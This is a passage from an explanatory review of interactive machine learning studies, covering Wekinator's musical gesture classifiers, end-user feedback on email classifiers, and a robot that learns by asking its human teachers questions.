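She trains the classifier, switches it on and moves her hand to control the drums. If the hi-hat comes in at the wrong moment, she stops, records the misclassified gesture with the correct label and trains again. Once both gestures work, she can add a third gesture for a third loop, or record examples in different lighting. If she likes an unplanned response, she may record more examples to reinforce it.

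Pausing to click on labels can interfere with a musical gesture. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2009), in *Play-along mapping of musical controllers*, describe an alternative in which the musician pretends to play along with a score. Wekinator pairs her movements with the synthesis program's settings at each moment, and after training she controls the sound herself.

### Judging by ear and by score

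*Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) reports three studies of how people judged the models they had trained. In the first, seven composers, six of them doctoral students, met for three hours a week over ten weeks and mostly built new instruments. In the second, a course assignment, 21 undergraduates each built a classifier that triggered sounds and a continuously controlled instrument. In the third, a professional cellist and composer used a bow with built-in sensors and trained eight classifiers to recognize aspects of her playing, such as bow direction.

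The composers, the students and the cellist could all test a model by playing it and listening, which Fiebrink and colleagues call direct evaluation, or by computing its cross-validation accuracy. CueFlik's graph showed the same kind of estimate, but held back one example at a time instead of the usual tenth of the examples. The composers never used cross-validation. The students used it about once per task and direct evaluation nearly five times. The cellist averaged 1.8 and 5.4, but the researchers required her to play and rate every version. Cross-validation took about a second, while she played for an average of 44 seconds before settling on a rating. She found the cross-validation score convenient for comparing several algorithms on the same examples.

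By playing the model, users learned things that a single accuracy figure leaves out. For example, two models could be tested on 20 examples of each of five gestures. One gets 8 wrong, all of them the gesture that starts the main beat, and scores 92 percent. The other gets 16 wrong, all of them a gesture that the performer never uses, and scores 84 percent. If half the gestures in her piece start the main beat, the first model would fail about 20 percent of the time on stage and the second would not fail at all.

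The cellist also cared about how a classifier behaved between two categories. As she drew the bow from the frog (the end she held) toward the middle, she wanted the label to change once, and cared less about exactly where. A nearest-neighbor classifier that uses only the closest example may switch back and forth there. Using more neighbors reduces this, and she sometimes did so. She also wanted the classifier to be confident, and said "Come on, be more sure than that!" to one that was correct but had low confidence.

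The composers' criteria departed further from accuracy. They valued complex and surprising mappings, and some added examples to make a model more complex. Several found that this complexity made their new instruments more like acoustic ones, which also relate movement to sound in complicated ways. Yet some also expected each chosen gesture to reproduce the exact sound they had paired with it. Many learning algorithms give up some accuracy on the training examples to do better on new ones, so they may fail to reproduce a pairing that the composer made on purpose.

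### When the better score meant a worse model

After the study, Fiebrink and colleagues compared the cellist's 1-to-10 rating of each classifier version with its cross-validation accuracy. The table lists the best versions from her first session, with the number of times she had trained each classifier by then. The last column, which also draws on a second session, gives the correlation between rating and accuracy across versions. A negative correlation means that more accurate versions tended to get lower ratings. Two classifiers had too few versions to calculate a correlation.

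| Classifier | Trainings | Accuracy | Rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow on or off the string | 2 | 83.5% | 10 | −0.50 |
| Bow direction | 5 | 87.3% | 10 | −0.74 |
| Bow speed | 21 | 87.5% | 9 | 0.65 |
| Horizontal position | 2 | 89.3% | 10 | −0.59 |
| Vertical position | 1 | 90.0% | 10 | −0.44 |
| Roll of the bow | 1 | 98.2% | 10 | – |
| Articulation | 5 | 98.8% | 9 | 0.93 |
| Grip | 1 | 100% | 10 | – |

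Each negative correlation comes from only a few versions of a model, so one bad early version could have made it negative. Across all the models, Fiebrink found a correlation of 0.69, which means the two measures mostly agreed. The reasons they sometimes disagreed are more informative than the size of the disagreements.

In an early training set for horizontal position, every example of one class had the wrong label. If the cellist had labeled all her strokes at the tip "frog" and all those at the frog "tip", the two would have been as easy to tell apart as before. Cross-validation accuracy could have been 100 percent because the test strokes would have had the same wrong labels. The classifier would have gotten both ends of the bow wrong, but she would have heard or seen the error on her first stroke.

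For the other three classifiers with negative correlations, Fiebrink and colleagues think the cellist probably let something irrelevant vary along with the category. If she played all her up-bows on one string and all her down-bows on another, the classifier could learn to recognize the string. Mixing the strings makes the task harder, so the score may fall even as the classifier becomes more useful. Cross-validation assumes that future examples will resemble the training set, and here the training set was flawed. Checking a reward model on held-out comparisons has the same limit, because if labelers consistently favor longer replies, the held-out comparisons will contain that preference too.

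As in Crayons, near copies among the examples may also make the scores too high, because Wekinator treats each moment of a gesture as a separate example. This weakens Fiebrink's comparison of the 98.8 percent score for articulation with lower scores in earlier studies of violin bowing, some of which tested several players.

Direct evaluation has its own weakness. The cellist could only find mistakes in the strokes she tried, and nobody else rated her classifiers. But *Wekinating 000000Swan* (Schedel, Perry and Fiebrink, 2011) describes a band that used Wekinator models in live performance, with a sensor bow and a Kinect motion camera.

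### Better examples and better bowing

Wekinator had no tutorials or hints, and most of the students had only rudimentary knowledge of machine learning. Apart from a class demonstration, they learned to train models by observing how their previous ones behaved. Ten of the 21 said they had learned to give examples that expressed their intentions more clearly. One advised tilting the laptop "all the way, as opposed to only halfway". Some worked out, without being taught, that they should record about the same number of examples for each category.

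Clear examples are not always the most useful, however. A model trained only on extreme tilts has little information about slight ones, which a performer may well use. The cellist's approach dealt with this better. For categories she knew were easy to learn, she varied the string, the speed and the part of the bow so that the classifier would work across all of them. For difficult categories, she kept these constant at first.

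The cellist rebuilt five of her classifiers from scratch in a second session, which gives a rough test of how much she had learned. She needed one training for the speed classifier, compared with 21 in the first session, and her final ratings were the same for all five. The other four showed no noticeable benefit from practice. She may therefore have learned mostly about bow speed.

The cellist also discovered a flaw in her own playing. Her articulation classifier kept confusing two bouncing strokes, spiccato and ricochet, and when she examined her technique, she found that her spiccato was too close to ricochet. She corrected it, and Fiebrink and colleagues report that both the classifier and the sound of the cello improved. Dudley and Kristensson warn that users who don't notice their own shortcomings as teachers will blame the system for a poor model. The cellist was unusually well placed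 to notice hers because she was an expert who knew how a good spiccato should sound.

### Settling for what the model can do

Many users changed what they were trying to build. Twelve students switched to different gestures, either because their first attempts failed or because a model did something unexpectedly useful. One student had meant to assign beats to particular tilts of the laptop, but the model began to respond to how far the laptop tilted in any direction. The student preferred that version and kept it, although it failed to do what was originally planned. Users make such changes deliberately, whereas labelers can shift their categories without noticing, even when they have no model to adapt to.

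Amershi and colleagues conclude from cases like these that researchers cannot study an interactive learning system separately from its user. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (Boukhelifa, 2018) recommends analyzing the algorithm's behavior and observing how useful the system is to people. But people's satisfaction will not show whether they have lowered their expectations to suit the model. Wekinator's students gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 to the statement that their models had learned what they wanted, but many had changed what they wanted by then. They also gave these ratings as part of their coursework, in a class that used the researchers' own software.

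Whether training Wekinator improved the cellist's playing is less clear for bow speed than for spiccato. Her sense of how fast she was bowing depended partly on how quickly she changed notes and bow direction, which the sensor features for speed did not capture well. She put colored markers on the bow and trained herself to move it at steady speeds. Her examples became cleaner and she liked the new model, but Fiebrink had wanted to build classifiers that fitted the cellist's existing technique without requiring her to adapt. Correcting her spiccato made her playing better by standards unrelated to Wekinator, whereas bowing at marked speeds mainly suited the classifier. The cellist also raised her demands, going from three categories of speed to five once three worked well.

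One student planned to trigger four beats by tilting the laptop but settled for three. Adding the fourth ruined two or three of the others, and cross-validation accuracy usually fell to 50 percent, so the student gave it up "for a much more accurate model". A poor default setting may have caused the problem. Several students complained that their models could not learn more than two or three categories, and Fiebrink found from the logs that they were using AdaBoost.M1, the first algorithm in Wekinator's alphabetical list. By default it combined decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single test.

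A stump divides the examples into two groups and gives each group one label. With four equally common beats, it can get at most two of them right, or 50 percent of the examples. AdaBoost.M1 stops adding stumps when a new one is wrong at least half the time, so it would have stopped at the first. With three beats, the best stump can reach 67 percent, and the algorithm can improve on that by adding more. The student's figures fit this explanation closely but don't prove it.

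Fiebrink later changed the default to full decision trees. The student's opinion of the three-beat instrument could not have exposed the fault, because by then the goal no longer included the fourth beat. Running cross-validation with a different algorithm on the original four-beat recordings would probably have revealed it within seconds.

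## What do people want to teach besides labels?

Fiebrink's cellist knew that some of her classifiers should ignore which string she was playing, but she could teach this to Wekinator only through examples. Users of Crayons and CueFlik also taught mainly by example. Researchers at Oregon State University wanted to know what people would say about a classifier's reasoning if given the chance, and whether a learning algorithm could use their comments.

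### Free-form remarks on an email classifier

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) used 122 emails from an employee of Enron, an energy company whose internal email is publicly available. The employee had sorted them into folders for personal mail, résumés, the company's bankruptcy and company news. Two standard algorithms predicted a folder for each message, and the researchers printed the messages with the predictions and an explanation of each one. Thirteen students without a computer science background then sat at a large table with pens and could circle words, cross things out and compare pages. The researchers used paper because people criticize more freely when a system doesn't look finished.

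Each student saw explanations in three styles. One gave a rule, such as filing everything from a certain sender under résumés. Another listed up to five words that counted for the predicted folder and up to five that counted against it. The third showed a similar training message and highlighted the words the two shared. Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand. Some liked the similarity explanations because they began with "Wow!", but only four students could correctly predict where that method would file a new message.

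Amershi and colleagues write in their 2014 overview that this experiment produced about 500 instances of feedback. That figure covers every remark the researchers coded, including 94 compliments and 41 expressions of confusion. The researchers based their closer analysis of what the students wanted to change on 331 suggestions.

| Suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words as features | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in company news |
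| Change the weight of a feature | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Extract features differently | 10% | Recognize web addresses, or look for typing errors |
| Combine features | 5% | Treat a first and last name as one unit |
| Use relations between messages or people | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 16% | Require as many words against a folder as for it |

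Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use roughly half of these suggestions. Changing a weight is easy. Some suggestions depended on knowledge that the messages alone don't supply, for instance that Ken Lay was Enron's chief executive. Others, such as looking for typing errors as a sign of personal mail, are easy to program once someone has thought of them, but no general method turns such a remark into a feature. Developers who collect written critiques of language-model outputs face a similar problem.

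Amershi and colleagues conclude that people "naturally" provide a wide variety of input, but the explanations influenced what the students suggested. The word lists prompted 69 percent of the suggestions about weights, and the similar messages prompted 63 percent of those about combining features. The researchers had also asked for help improving the predictions, so the experiment can't show how often people would volunteer such advice about their own email.

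The students sometimes criticized the explanation when they meant to criticize the classifier. One complained that two messages had only the word "points" in common, but the algorithm had used all the words, and the explanation displayed only those with the highest weights. A program that acted on this complaint would have tried to correct a fault the classifier did not have. The students also disagreed with the predicted folder 28 percent of the time. Judged by the original owner's filing, they were right to disagree in 22 percent of all predictions and wrong in 6 percent.

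### Editing a classifier's reasons

*Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email program that lets people directly change the reasons behind its predictions, an approach Kulesza later called explanatory debugging. The idea came from the Whyline, a tool that lets a programmer select part of a program's output and ask why it happened. In the email program, a user can ask why a message is going to one folder and not another. The answer includes a chart with a bar for each word, placed between "Required" and "Forbidden". When the user drags a bar, the program recalculates its predictions for the whole inbox and highlights in red the messages that have changed folders.

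The program uses naive Bayes, an algorithm that estimates from the training messages how likely each word is to occur in a message from each folder. This likelihood is the word's weight for that folder. To classify a new message, the algorithm multiplies the weights of the words in the message by one minus the weight of every word not in the message. It does this for each folder and compares the products. The method is "naive" because it treats the words in a folder as independent of each other. Suppose there are only two folders, each with the same number of training messages, and only three words.

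| Word | Weight for Systems | Weight for Resumes |
|---|---|---|
| server | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| experience | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| please | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A message says "The server needs someone with experience". The product for Systems is 0.4 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.02, and for Resumes it is 0.1 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.03. The classifier gives Resumes a probability of 60 percent and chooses it. The user disagrees and asks why the message isn't going to Systems. She notices that "please" has the same weight for both folders, although she rarely sees the word in mail from the systems group, and she lowers its weight for Systems to 0.1. The product for Systems becomes 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036, which raises its probability to 55 percent, and the classifier moves the message there.

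Another message, "Please log out by five", contains only the third word. Before the change, the products were 0.27 for Systems and 0.18 for Resumes, so the classifier filed it correctly. Now the product for Systems is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054, so the classifier gives Resumes a probability of 77 percent and moves the message there. The user's correction fixed one message but misfiled another, even though she may be right that the systems group seldom writes "please".

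Kulesza and colleagues gave the program to 22 students, who worked in pairs so that they would discuss what they were doing. Five folders held 20 training messages each, and the pairs had 40 minutes to file 50 more. On average, a pair filed about 16 messages and ran into 29 barriers (moments of confusion or difficulty). The number of barriers per pair ranged from seven to 66, and barriers were as frequent at the end of the session as at the beginning.

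Difficulty choosing which word to change accounted for 40 percent of the barriers, and 16 of the 22 participants mentioned it afterwards. They had about 6,000 words to choose from. Another 28 percent of the barriers concerned the effect of a change on other predictions, as in the case of "please". Only 12 percent concerned how to move a bar or how far. The students could operate the program, but often didn't know where to intervene. They asked most for concrete advice on which weights to change, by how much and with what result.

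Much of the confusion about other predictions came from what Kulesza and colleagues call the popularity effect. Once a folder contained many more messages than the others, the classifier tended to send the remaining mail there too, and a reasonable correction could move dozens of messages to the wrong folders. Some pairs made the problem worse by working on one folder at a time.

Hiding words that have little influence on the current prediction would make the choice easier. Kulesza and colleagues were cautious about this because they wanted the explanation to represent the classifier's reasoning fully, so that users could correct any part of it. Ease and completeness had already conflicted in the paper experiment, where nobody said anything positive about the words that counted against a folder, even though the classifier used them. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes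 a recent system that offers more modest control, letting users indicate which features matter in the examples they have given.

### Did word feedback make the classifiers better?

Kulesza and colleagues could not objectively measure whether participants in the 2011 study made their classifiers more accurate, because the students were filing strangers' email and often disagreed with the original owner about the right folder. The students rated their own success at a median of three out of five. Amershi and colleagues nevertheless write that most participants significantly increased their classifiers' accuracy, a result that Kulesza and colleagues do not report. Amershi and colleagues may have had in mind a separate experiment by Wong and colleagues, which Kulesza and colleagues cite. It used less subjective material, and people who marked the important features ended up with significantly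 more accurate classifiers than people who labeled examples.

The group's earlier experiments had mixed results. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) added the suggestions that the 13 students had written on paper to a naive Bayes classifier as constraints. If a student had rejected a word, the classifier stopped using it. If a student had given a word more importance for a folder, the classifier had to treat it as stronger evidence for that folder than for the others, and to try to rank it above the ten most informative words that the student had not chosen. They compared this classifier with one that received only the students' corrected folders.

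The constraints lowered accuracy by 5 percent on average when the students had responded to word lists, and by about 3 percent when they had responded to similar messages. With the word lists, ten of the 13 students would have had a better classifier if the program had ignored their suggestions. Some suggestions, such as "enron" for the folder of Enron news, added nothing because the classifier had already learned that association. Others involved too few words to change many predictions, or pushed the classifier's remaining weights to poor values.

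The same suggestions worked better in a method that Stumpf and colleagues call user co-training. It turns a student's chosen words into a simple second classifier, which picks the folder with the most matching words. This classifier files unsorted messages, and the ones it is most confident about become training examples for naive Bayes. With the suggestions prompted by word lists, co-training beat training on the corrected folders alone for 11 of the 13 students. With those prompted by similar messages, it did so in seven of 12 cases, which was not a significant improvement.

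Co-training helped most where the corrected folders alone had given an accuracy below 50 percent. That is a very weak baseline, because 283 of the 371 test messages were personal and a program that filed everything as personal would have scored 76 percent. The comparison between constraints and co-training is still informative because both used the same suggestions. Whether feedback about words helps depends heavily on how the algorithm uses it, which the person giving the feedback can't see.

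*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) tried co-training in a working program. Students had 40 minutes to correct folders, add and delete words, and raise the weights of words. Of the 43 participants, 30 had complete data, and for 18 of those 30, word feedback produced a better classifier than the baseline, which was trained on the original owners' folders. That is weak evidence of a benefit, because if the feedback made no difference on average, 18 or more of 30 people would still come out ahead about 18 percent of the time.

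The effect of word feedback varied widely between participants, from raising accuracy by 54 percent to lowering it by 46 percent. Participants who took longer between filing messages tended to get better classifiers, perhaps because they chose their words more carefully. But a classifier with little training data is unstable whatever the user does. One classifier, trained on the original owners' labels, recognized many messages from the Systems folder after 50 examples and almost none after 51.

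On the screen, this instability appeared as a "wall of red", the researchers' name for one small change moving most of the inbox. Twelve participants complained about it, and one described the experience as "1 step forward, 2 steps back". Sixteen participants, possibly including some of the same people, complained that the program had learned too little from them. The group also noticed that co-training frustrated users because its final weights could differ from the ones they had entered, so the program seemed to ignore their instructions. This is why Kulesza and colleagues made their 2011 program keep each weight close to the user's choice. That gives users more predictable control, but the program also reproduces their mistakes more closely. In the 2008 experiment, participants filed messages the way the original owners had only 64 percent of the time.

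Stumpf and colleagues relate these results to a theory that people decide whether to give a tool their attention by weighing the expected benefit against the effort and the risk. By that standard, word feedback can be not worth the effort even if it helps on average, because it takes time and the user may not find out whether it helped her.

### Steering errors and combining models

People may also know which mistakes matter most to them. For example, losing a real message to the junk folder is usually worse than seeing one advertisement. A confusion matrix is a common way to display a classifier's mistakes. It is a table with a row for each true category and a column for each predicted one, and each cell counts the items with that combination. ManiMatrix, which Kapoor and colleagues built in 2010, lets a user click arrows in this table to ask for more or fewer errors of a particular type.

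The program behind the table assigns a cost to each type of error and chooses the category with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a filter gives a message an 80 percent chance of being junk. If both errors cost 1, moving the message to the junk folder has an expected cost of 0.2 and leaving it in the inbox has an expected cost of 0.8, so the filter moves it. If losing a real message costs 10, the expected cost of moving it rises to 2, and the message stays. The filter now moves a message only when the chance that it is junk exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent, a threshold the user doesn't need to know about.

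ManiMatrix then colors the cells whose counts have changed, so the user can see whether the adjustment made results worse elsewhere in the table. Amershi and colleagues report that people new to machine learning could quickly and effectively change a classifier's decisions as they wanted. This kind of control lets the user decide how to act on the classifier's probabilities but doesn't improve them. That may be enough when the classifier is good but its decisions don't match her priorities.

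EnsembleMatrix (Talbot and colleagues, 2009) applies the same display to several classifiers. Practitioners often combine classifiers into an ensemble, which takes a weighted vote and can be more accurate than any of its members. Finding good weights normally takes much trial and error. In EnsembleMatrix, the user moves a point in a two-dimensional control to change how much each classifier counts, and watches the confusion matrix change. The user can also divide the matrix into parts and choose different weights for each. According to Amershi and colleagues, participants ranging from novices to experts needed no more than an hour to match the best published ensembles on the same data.

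Kulesza and colleagues classify EnsembleMatrix as a tool for experts, and it does require individual classifiers that are already trained. ManiMatrix and EnsembleMatrix both need a substantial set of correctly labeled items to count errors. Someone with 20 messages in each folder would have a nearly empty table. If she kept adjusting until the table looked good, she could also fit the classifier to those particular messages, much as some CueFlik users did when they tried to raise the estimate on their graph.

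### Learning how a system works

All these forms of control rely on people being willing to learn something about the model. A 2012 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a music recommender suggests that many are. They gave users a 15-minute tutorial on how the program chose songs and how controls such as rating a song or steering toward particular musical features affected it. The users responded well to these details, and those who learned more about the recommender while using it were more satisfied with its choices.

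Understanding the system may have helped them get better recommendations, but people who liked what they heard may also have explored the controls more and so come to understand the system better. The satisfaction ratings can't show that the recommendations improved, for the same reason as in the Wekinator class. Still, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that ordinary users always prefer a system that hides its workings. Explanations can also help people label by giving them context for each item.

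People can correct a recommender without learning much about it if the controls use terms they already know. Vig, Sen and Riedl (2011) let visitors to the film website MovieLens respond to a suggestion by asking for something similar but, for example, less violent. The program then used descriptions that other visitors had attached to films to find similar ones with the requested difference. Amershi and colleagues report that 89 percent of participants liked the feature and 79 percent wanted it to stay. Such controls avoid the difficulty Kulesza's students had with 6,000 words, since people choosing a film already know what "violent" means.

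### The supply of teachers

Patrice Simard's group at Microsoft Research treated the person's side of this exchange as a separate field, which they called machine teaching. Their ICE system, described in 2014, was meant to let people without machine-learning expertise build models for categories that are rare in very large collections. Users could suggest examples and useful features as well as answer requests for labels.

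In a 2017 paper, Simard and colleagues argued that organizations wanted far more models than the available experts could build. They proposed to meet this demand by increasing the number of people who could teach models and making each teacher more productive, whereas most research tries to improve the learning algorithm. They thought a teacher should be able to work without knowing which algorithm is doing the learning, as a programmer can work without knowing how a compiler translates her code.

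Dudley and Kristensson also list describing features and choosing a model's settings as ways a user can refine the model. But the Oregon State experiments suggest that letting more people teach models will not by itself produce more good teachers. Kulesza's students could use their program after a 20-minute tutorial, but they got stuck on which word to change as often at the end of the session as at the start. It is also hard to keep the teacher's work separate from the algorithm when the same advice lowers accuracy under one method and raises it under another.

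## How do people respond when a learning system asks them questions?

Kulesza's students often didn't know which word to change. Active learning spares people this kind of choice, because the model picks the items and the person only has to answer. In the most common form, uncertainty sampling, the model picks the items whose labels it predicts with the least confidence.

A junk filter might give three emails probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.51 of being junk. It would file all three as junk, but it asks about the third. A standard measure of uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The three emails score 0.29, 0.88 and 1.00 bits. An oracle's answer is always correct and removes all the uncertainty about an email, so the filter gains the most information by asking about the third.

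An email that a spam filter is uncertain about may be just as hard for a real user to judge. For example, she might call an advertisement junk one day and not another if it came from a shop where she once bought shoes. Suppose she labels borderline messages correctly 70 percent of the time and clear ones 98 percent of the time. The uncertainty her answer removes is then the uncertainty about what she will say, minus the part due to her own mistakes.

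| Probability of junk | Uncertainty (bits) | How often she is right | Uncertainty her answer removes (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 98% | 0.22 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 98% | 0.75 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 70% | 0.12 |

With these numbers, uncertainty sampling picks the worst of the three emails to ask about. But an item that is hard for the model isn't always hard for the person. A filter trained on English mail may give 0.51 to an ordinary advertisement in Portuguese because the words weren't in its training data, and a user who reads Portuguese would label it at once. The probability is 0.51 in both cases, so the designer can't use it to tell which email the user will find easy to label.

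### Fewer labels, but not always less time

A great deal of evidence shows that active learning reduces the number of labels a model needs. But Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, point out that most of the reported gains come from experiments with an automated oracle. In these experiments, researchers typically hide the labels of items that are already labeled and reveal each one when the algorithm asks for it.

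Such experiments usually count labels and ignore the time each one takes. If a random email takes six seconds to label and a borderline one takes twelve, a method that needs 50 borderline labels instead of 100 random ones saves no time. Settles, Craven and Friedland addressed this problem in *Active Learning with Real Annotation Costs* (2008), one of several studies that Cakmak and colleagues cite on how much effort different questions take to answer.

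In CueFlik, the images that active learning selected did not significantly improve people's rules, which gave a reason to doubt that the theoretical gains would carry over to ordinary users. But CueFlik's users could ignore those images without keeping anyone waiting for a reply. Cakmak and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology studied a more demanding case, in which a robot faces its teacher across a table and asks her for examples.

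### Questions that people did not recognize

People taught the robot, Simon, by arranging paper cutouts on a table and telling it whether the arrangement was, for example, a house. An early version of Simon couldn't speak, so it asked for a new example by pointing at one of the two pieces in the arrangement, looking toward a group of other pieces, and lighting its ears in the color of the piece it wanted.

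In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had seven people teach a robot, Simon, that asked questions through gestures, and two others teach it without any questions. Five of the seven did not realize the gestures were questions. Some thought Simon was pointing at a relevant shape, or that red ears meant it was angry. These five took about 32 minutes on average to finish teaching, compared with 22 minutes for the other four participants, and they gave nearly twice as large a share of uninformative examples as the two whom Simon asked nothing. Chao and colleagues suspect the gestures gave people the wrong idea of how Simon learned and discouraged them from working through the possibilities systematically. The groups are far too small to establish this, but the researchers gave Simon a voice before running the full experiment.

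The two people who did understand the questions both wanted a more active role. One answered every question and taught all four concepts perfectly, but when the questions stopped, he became "skeptical" and began to test Simon himself. The other thought the questions were inefficient and sometimes wanted to "disobey" them. The two people who had received no questions said they wished Simon would ask some, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

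### Four ways for Simon to learn

In the full experiment, 24 people who were not experts in machine learning each taught Simon four concepts. The 24 cutouts differed in color, shape and size, and each arrangement had one piece above another, which made 552 possible arrangements. A house, for example, was any pink triangle above any square. The teacher could say that an arrangement was or was not a house, or test Simon by asking. An experimenter entered what the teacher said, so speech recognition errors did not affect the results.

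Teaching even this simple concept exactly takes careful planning. After the teacher has shown Simon one house, the definition could depend on any combination of its six properties (the color, shape and size of each piece), which leaves 63 possibilities. If she swaps the pink triangle for a green one of the same size and says the result is not a house, Simon can conclude that the color of the top piece matters. Each well-chosen example rules out about half of the remaining definitions, so six are enough. But the teacher has to think of all six and remember which ones she has already shown. Simon could keep track of the examples itself, and it asked for arrangements on which the remaining definitions disagreed.

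Each participant taught one concept in each of four modes:

- In the passive mode, Simon never asked a question.
- In the constant mode, it asked one after every label.
- In the conditional mode, it asked only when the last label had taught it nothing, or when it could already classify more than 80 percent of the possible arrangements.
- In the on-request mode, it asked only when the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?"

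The experimenter told participants that they did not have to do what Simon asked. Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), gives the detailed results. The accuracy score falls when Simon accepts wrong arrangements or rejects right ones. The number of labels is averaged only over teachers from whom Simon learned the exact concept.

| Mode | Teachers who taught the exact concept | Labels needed | Final accuracy | Time (minutes) | Enjoyment (1–7) |
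|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 6 of 24 | 10.7 | 78% | 6.8 | 4.92 |
| Constant | 24 of 24 | 8.3 | 100% | 5.5 | 5.46 |
| Conditional | 23 of 24 | 8.4 | 99% | 5.7 | 5.46 |
| On request | 20 of 24 | 9.3 | 98% | 6.3 | 6.04 |

The questions helped Simon a great deal, and it learned about as well when it asked only some of the time. The three modes with questions did not differ significantly in accuracy or in the number of labels needed, but that does not prove they were equally good. The on-request mode, which had the weakest figures, depends on the teacher remembering to invite questions. Some participants complained that when they forgot, it was much like teaching in the passive mode.

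The improvement over the passive mode may be partly due to practice, because every participant taught in that mode first. Cakmak and colleagues also paired each mode with the same concept for every participant, so some of the differences between modes could come from the concepts. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 6 successful teachers to 24 when each concept had three defining properties.

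Simon's questions did not save a significant amount of time. Many teachers kept teaching after Simon had learned the concept because they couldn't tell that it had. They underestimated its accuracy by four to six percentage points when it asked questions, but overestimated it when it didn't, putting it at 88 percent when the true figure was 78. Overestimating is more harmful because it leads people to stop too soon. Cakmak and colleagues think a robot could save its teachers time by showing more clearly when it has finished learning.

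### Did people prefer occasional questions?

Amershi and colleagues, who include Cakmak, write in their 2014 overview that the constant questions annoyed people and made them understand the robot less well, and that people preferred both forms of occasional questioning. Participants' comments on the constant mode include "turned my brain off", "lost track of what I was trying to teach" and "made me feel unnecessary". Others liked it, and one called it "really easy because I didn't have to think".

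The ratings support only part of this account. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how clear an idea they had of what Simon knew at 5.08 with constant questions and 5.17 in both the conditional and on-request modes, but only 4.08 in the passive mode. As the table shows, they enjoyed the constant and conditional modes equally. Participants chose directly between only two modes, conditional and on-request, and 16 of the 24 chose on-request. The eight who chose the conditional mode said it took less effort and seemed more balanced.

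According to the 2010 article, only the on-request mode was significantly more enjoyable than the passive one. A table in Cakmak's thesis lists this result under the conditional mode instead, but two of the table's columns are probably swapped, because the signs of some other results in them don't match the averages.

Constant questions had their clearest effect on people's sense of control. On a scale from 1 (the participant had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), participants rated the constant mode 4.46 on average. Each of the two occasional modes averaged 3.25, which was significantly lower. People felt more in charge when Simon asked less often, and most liked deciding when it could ask, but the experiment does not show that they generally preferred occasional questions to constant ones.

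### When people declined to answer

Unlike an oracle, Simon's teachers did not answer every question. They answered 79 percent of the questions in the constant mode, 69 percent in the conditional mode and 66 percent in the on-request mode. Cakmak and colleagues had expected people to answer a larger share when Simon asked fewer questions, but the share fell.

The main reason seems to be that more of the questions in the conditional mode were useless. Simon could ask for only one piece to be replaced at a time, so an arrangement that differed in both pieces took two requests, and Simon could often already answer the first correctly. Useless questions made up 7 percent of the total in the constant mode and 26 percent in the conditional mode. People answered nearly the same share of the informative questions in both modes, 84 percent in the constant mode and 87 percent in the conditional mode,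 and declined most of the useless ones. Some people tested Simon on the arrangement it had just asked for and found that it already gave the right answer.

People may also have declined useful questions that did not fit their plans. Someone working through all the possible colors of the top piece may not want to stop for a question about the bottom one. Cakmak and colleagues suggest that the best question may be one that both informs the model and suits the teacher's strategy. A system that asks such questions would be hard to build, because it would have to work out that strategy.

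### Asking just enough about films

A recommendation service usually doesn't need to know everything about its user. *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2011) describes a website that can either recommend a film or ask a question, such as whether the user likes horror. Each action has a cost, and the paper's algorithm tries to reach a good set of recommendations at the lowest total cost rather than identify the user's taste exactly. If three descriptions of the user's taste are still possible and the same five films would suit all of them, the website doesn't need to ask more questions.

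Guillory and Bilmes consider it unrealistic to assume error-free answers. If the website rejected a description after a single contradictory answer, a careless click could rule out the true one. In a simple version of their method, the website rejects a description only after a set number of contradictions. They prove that the algorithm's worst-case cost is at most 1 + ln(κα|H|) times that of the best possible strategy, where |H| is the number of descriptions, κ the number of contradictions and α the quality that the recommendations must reach. Tolerating more contradictions therefore raises the bound. With 100 descriptions, three contradictions and a quality threshold of 10, the algorithm could cost up to nine times as much as the best strategy, though it will often do much better.

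Amershi and colleagues report that users of this system reacted much like Simon's teachers, but they do not give figures. The algorithm was not designed to prevent that reaction. It adds up the costs of its actions, so a question about horror adds the same amount whether it is the first question or the twentieth. If people become more annoyed with each question, the algorithm will underestimate the burden of a long series. Before Simon was built, other researchers had studied the separate problem of how a system might weigh the value of a question against the interruption.

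### What to show with a question

What a system shows with a question can also make it easier or harder to answer. In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) studied five things that earlier systems had varied when asking people for labels: the amount of context, the level of context, the system's own prediction, its uncertainty about that prediction, and a request for feedback. In one of two studies, participants sorted strangers' emails into categories and judged whether strangers could be interrupted during various activities. In the other, participants labeled sensor recordings of their own physical activity.

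According to Amershi and colleagues, people in both studies labeled most accurately when the system gave them enough context and its prediction but not its uncertainty. Context helps because a few seconds of motion data mean little to someone who doesn't know when or where they were recorded. The benefit of predictions is harder to interpret. If a system is right 80 percent of the time and people accept whatever it suggests, their labels will be 80 percent accurate. That may be better than they would manage alone, but the system learns nothing from its own predictions. So a gain in accuracy from showing predictions is useful for training only if people still correct the wrong ones.

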